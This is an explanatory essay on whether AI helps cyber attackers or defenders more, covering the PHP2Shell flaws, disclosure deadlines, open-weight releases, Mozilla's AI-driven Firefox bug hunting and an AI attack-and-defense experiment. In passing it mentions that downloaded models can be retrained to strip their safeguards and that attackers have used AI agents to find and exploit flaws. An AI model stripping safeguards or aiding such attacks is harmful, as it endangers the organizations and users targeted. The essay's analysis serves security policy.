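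Details leaked the day before. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report from Amazon that dates the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws to October 17. The target was a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Attempts rose quickly once the fixes were public. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by late that evening.

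Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. According to Riley, a day after the patches, the company behind the security program Wordfence had not confirmed any break-ins among the more than five million sites it protects. The most serious known case is a campaign that took over 25 servers, including some in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes it to a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI. Whittaker credits the private warning period with preventing much worse damage, but adds that defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a flaw that was easier to exploit.

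Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers also run outdated versions of PHP. In November, another flaw reopened the same route of attack. These problems, along with PaperCut's faulty first patch, weaken the assumption that a patch ends the threat.

AI also makes attackers more likely to find a flaw without reading about it. *SecBlog Weekly 013* (Reed, 2026) summarizes an Amazon report on a two-day hacking campaign against East Asian universities in September. The attackers' AI agents found a flaw in a medical-imaging program, and Amazon could find no earlier mention of the flaw. If attackers can increasingly do this, keeping flaws secret protects defenders less, so disclosing them does less harm. But AI also helps less skilled attackers use what defenders disclose, which makes disclosure more dangerous until people have installed the patch.

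Organizations that report flaws have responded by giving software makers less time to fix them. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for serious flaws, will cut its period of secrecy from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details after a patch appears creates a false sense of secrecy. The team is moving gradually because several software makers warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws.

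In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cuts its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws it reports, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic says that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it already sees more rediscovery. But it doesn't say how often rediscovery happens, and in Rescorla's model, whether announcing a flaw is worthwhile depends partly on that rate.

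Publishing software flaws therefore still helps defenders more mainly where a few organizations can install a patch for everyone else, as large web hosts did with PHP. Schools that ran their own PaperCut servers had to notice the warning and act on it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe treated the ease of spreading patches as a general advantage of software over locks. But that ease varies widely between products, and now that attacks can follow within hours, some software is closer to the master-key case.

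### Who should get a powerful model first?

Releasing a model differs from announcing a flaw because a model is a general tool that can be used on flaws nobody has found yet. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access, give selected defenders earlier or wider access, or publish the weights for anyone to download. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers consider ways of sharing that favor security.

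Early access is meant to give defenders knowledge before attackers have it. Anthropic offers maintainers who apply free scans of important open-source projects with its strongest models, and it relaxes some of its models' restrictions for security professionals it has verified. PHP's maintainers did something similar when they shared their fixes early, but the information leaked, and that risk grows with the number of defenders who receive it. Kershaw (2026) reports in *This Week In Security* that in November the research firm that had reported the PHP flaws went public early with a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, because that one had leaked too. Access to a model on a company's own computers is easier to control, since the company can withdraw it and the user never holds a copy.

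Publishing the weights gives up that control. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce the danger beforehand by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so attackers still received a far more capable tool when Moonshot published the weights in November. The removal also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to test their own systems.

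One security argument for open weights is that they help defenders who would otherwise lack access to capable models. According to Whittaker, the foundation that maintains PHP is badly underfunded, and its number of contributors has not grown as bug reports have increased. Such a group may not qualify for a company's access program, or may not want to depend on one. Safeguards on commercial models can also hinder defenders, because a request to test a server for weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Withholding a model also achieves little if attackers already have one that is about as good.

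Supporters of openness can also cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss. Swire argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws in code are hard to keep secret and outsiders who find them prompt programmers to fix them. His argument applies only partly to AI models. Outsiders can study published weights and report what they find, but the developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

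That is also the main argument against open weights. When OpenAI discovered hackers using ChatGPT to write phishing messages, it closed their accounts. The PaperCut attacker used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, and no company can cut off someone running a downloaded copy. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. Equal access still leaves the school at a disadvantage, because it has to find time to patch all its servers and the attacker needs only one that is unpatched.

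Both arguments depend on which other open models are available. A model that only matches existing ones gives attackers little new, and small defenders may benefit from the extra choice. A model far ahead of other open models gives many attackers new capabilities at once, so the case for delaying its release is stronger. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about other people's publications applies here too, because no delay will last if every developer justifies releasing its model by pointing to the next release from its rivals.

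Delay helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Most of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find vulnerabilities with its own models, were still unfixed in November 2026.

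## Can defenders repair systems as fast as AI exposes their flaws?

Some software makers expect backlogs of unfixed flaws to be temporary. They reason that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so if defenders fix them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have few left to exploit.

### The case that defenders win in the end

Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of the Firefox web browser, argues in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that attackers have had the advantage because a browser is too large for its makers to check completely and an attacker needs only one gap. Automated tools caught some kinds of mistakes, but finding the rest took scarce experts who could reason through the code. An attacker could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, but no defender could afford to do that for every part of the program. If AI can find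 whatever an expert can, defenders can search the whole program at low cost.

As far as Holley's team has seen, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that people can, but none that would be beyond an elite human researcher. Holley therefore doubts that future models will keep finding strange new kinds of flaws.

A program's makers also have the advantage of holding the source code and being able to test it before release. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that companies such as Google could soon have AI agents search all the software they rely on and fix any flaws before anyone uses it. The paper gives an early example in which Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and removed it before release. Makers can also rewrite old code in safer programming languages or prove mathematically that it meets its specification, which is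 called formal verification. Holding the source code is less of an advantage for open-source programs such as Firefox, because attackers can read that code too.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

### What happened at Firefox

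Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April.

Mythos found 271 of the April bugs in a single project. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111 with a mix of Mythos, other models and older methods. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as opening a web page could trigger them. But an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over Firefox, because it runs each website in a restricted process called a sandbox, and one bug is rarely enough. Mozilla generally doesn't check whether a bug would work in a real attack.

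A well-staffed software maker can therefore multiply its rate of repair within months, but doing so takes up much more of its engineers' time. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. By November, the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*).

These figures don't show how many flaws remain or whether attackers now break into Firefox less often. Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not yet found all the bugs. It did find some evidence that older defenses were working. Its engineers had earlier redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole class of sandbox escapes, and the logs showed many failed attempts by the models to escape that way. Unlike a patch for a single bug, such a redesign also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

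### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

By mid-November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded vulnerabilities across all software that year. Another count stood at 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

Many of the recorded flaws had been in the software for years, so a doubling in their number doesn't mean software became twice as unsafe. Reporting habits also changed. Mozilla used to group memory bugs found by its own staff under shared public identifiers, and in one April release three entries covered 316 bugs. It now publishes each bug separately, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026).

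VulnCheck also found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. This suggests that most recorded flaws never matter to attackers, but because the total has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. The share is also an unreliable measure, because more organizations may now register flaws, which raises only the number recorded. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate the share for this reason.

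Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Most of the increase came from attackers quickly turning already patched flaws into attacks, and zero days contributed less. In one case, an AI agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more were doing so within a week.

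Microsoft provides the clearest sign that a large software maker can keep writing patches. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, exceeding its previous record for an entire year, which was 1,261 in 2020 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with an average of around 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

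Microsoft's totals don't show how many customers have installed the patches. Corporate security teams often have to test updates first to make sure they don't break other programs. Customers can at least prioritize the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By October, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalog of exploited flaws that year.

Smaller projects seem to be further behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. In early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with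 Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The ledger understates how much repair AI has brought about overall. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in a single release, more than the ledger's total.

Not every entry in the ledger is a real flaw awaiting repair. People had checked only a minority of its 37,966 findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that, as of October, the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it identifies human checking as the bottleneck. Anthropic's new scanning service passes some of that work to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.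 That is only one project, but every rejected report takes time that its volunteers could have spent on repairs.

Microsoft, Mozilla and the open-source projects in the ledger have very different repair rates. In the variation of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model that allows for incomplete repair, the repair rate determines whether more searching for flaws ever starts to help the defender.

### Are the flaws running out?

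After Mozilla had fixed the bugs that Mythos found in Firefox, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber identified 81 previously undisclosed flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. Mythos may have missed them, or programmers may have introduced some of them later. Either way, Firefox still had flaws after one thorough search with a strong model.

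GPT-6 Cyber could not find bugs that Mozilla had already removed, so the 81 flaws don't show how much the two models' discoveries overlap. A better test would run both models on the same version. Suppose one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The first model has found half of the flaws that the second found, so if the searches are independent, it has probably found about half of all the flaws, and the program contains roughly 200. If only four flaws appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 2,000. If the models tend to notice the same mistakes, the estimate will be too low.

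VulnCheck's review gives only weak evidence of how much Anthropic's findings overlap with what attackers are likely to find. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings, or 4.4%, as duplicates, but people had checked only a fraction of the findings, so the true share could be much higher. Some duplicates may also repeat Anthropic's own discoveries, which would not be evidence of overlap with attackers.

AI also affects how many new flaws programmers create. Holley warns in a footnote that if AI writes more of a program, the code may become more than people can understand, and its bugs may grow complex faster than anyone's ability to find them improves. Andrew Lohn raised a related concern in a 2025 analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarizes his view as being that AI will probably give defenders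 more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it may also help them design systems with fewer weaknesses.

These are predictions, and neither Holley nor Lohn estimates the size of the effect. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as programmers submit it. If that works, Mozilla could catch many new flaws before release, but software makers who publish AI-written code without such checks would add more flaws.

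### Attacks began to rise later

For much of 2026, discoveries of flaws surged without an obvious matching rise in attacks. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. In September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is compatible with Google's figures, since attackers can use a wider range of flaws without a similar rise in the number of attacks.

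In late October, Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, still saw no exploitation on an industrial scale, but he thought it was more or less inevitable (Ellis, 2026, *Dichotomies*).

By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

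Attacks on OpenEMR, a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to manage patients' health records, show how little time defenders may have. VulnCheck set up decoy copies around the world after publishing a batch of new flaws on November 8. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over the following 23 days. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses and hit decoys, so they don't show how many clinics suffered break-ins. None of the eight flaws involved appeared in the US catalog of exploited flaws, so a clinic that patched only the flaws listed there would have remained exposed to all eight.

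### Why defenders may stay slower

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in a September blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. As Martin describes the reasoning, an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or fails, but a defender's AI often has no such signal, since a quiet network might be secure or might contain an undetected intruder.

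Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon therefore thinks that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. He advises starting with low-risk tasks such as summarizing threat reports, and judging further automation partly by how predictable and reversible its effects are.

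This argument is strongest for changes to live systems and weaker for finding flaws before release. Mozilla's AI agents get a clear signal too, because they write a test for each suspected bug and run it to see whether the program fails. Software makers can also test a patch on copies of their software. But they cannot reproduce every customer's network, so the problem returns when customers install the patch.

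In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone focus on "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% required a second proof of identity at login.

This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. According to Murphy and Stone, a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks, while vulnerable targets have been plentiful. If AI makes attacks cheap enough, these firms become worth attacking, as the 2018 report predicted for spear phishing targets.

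AI also shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers use it, so these firms would have to become faster than today's best defenders just to stay safe. Murphy and Stone expect many to invest only after an attack has hurt them. Customers whose data leaks bear part of the damage, which further weakens the firms' incentive to prevent it. Their doubt about whether these firms will invest is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that growing investment by both sides eventually helps defenders.

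Cheaper AI could still help small firms if someone else did the work for them. Hosting companies can install patches for their customers, as they did with PHP, and cheap automated tools could do some of the work of staff that small firms cannot afford. Replacing old systems would take longer. Ellis thinks AI could rewrite much of today's software within 18 months but that organizations could not deploy the new versions that quickly. Better code would not fix other weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, which Ellis considers easier to attack and harder to fix at scale.

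### An experiment with AI on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents were better at attack or defense. The test consisted of 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with built-in flaws. Each team had one AI agent defending its own computer and another attacking the opponent's, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had full administrative control of their computers, while the attackers started with only an internet address.

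With two teams per match, there were 46 attempts at each task:

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| The defender also kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers under the simplest definition of success. The difference was no longer statistically significant under the two stricter definitions, including when defenders also had to keep services running.

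Balassone and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favors attackers. The results also illustrate Chismon's concern, because 14 of the 25 defenders that patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available, although the cause was sometimes another change they had made.

The experiment is weak evidence about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The first comparison overstates the defenders' success because patching one flaw is much easier than securing a computer. The two sides didn't differ significantly under the stricter definitions, but 46 attempts are too few to show that they were equally good. The most common outcome was a draw in which neither team captured anything. The lead researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. Models have improved greatly since Claude Sonnet 4, and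 a repeat with current models and longer matches could test whether defenders have become better at repairing systems without breaking them.

Others consider the question open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* called it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit that runs security services for the web, says in the group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that nobody knows which side will have the overall advantage, though he considers AI's reports of flaws much more reliable than they were in 2025.

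### Has technology often changed the balance?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that new technology tends to strengthen both attackers and defenders. As evidence, Tabarrok points out that weapons have changed enormously over the centuries, but the rate of deaths in conflict shows no corresponding lasting trend. Tabarrok is therefore skeptical of predictions of a decisive shift toward attackers.

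Cullen O'Keefe, who works on law and AI policy, objected that conflict deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance, because they also depend on how often states choose to fight. Nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has discouraged their owners from using them. Deaths could therefore stay level or fall while attacking became easier.

Counts of cyberattacks have the same weakness. If Murphy and Stone are right, many firms have escaped attack because criminals had too few skilled people to reach them, so a low number of break-ins was not evidence of good defenses.
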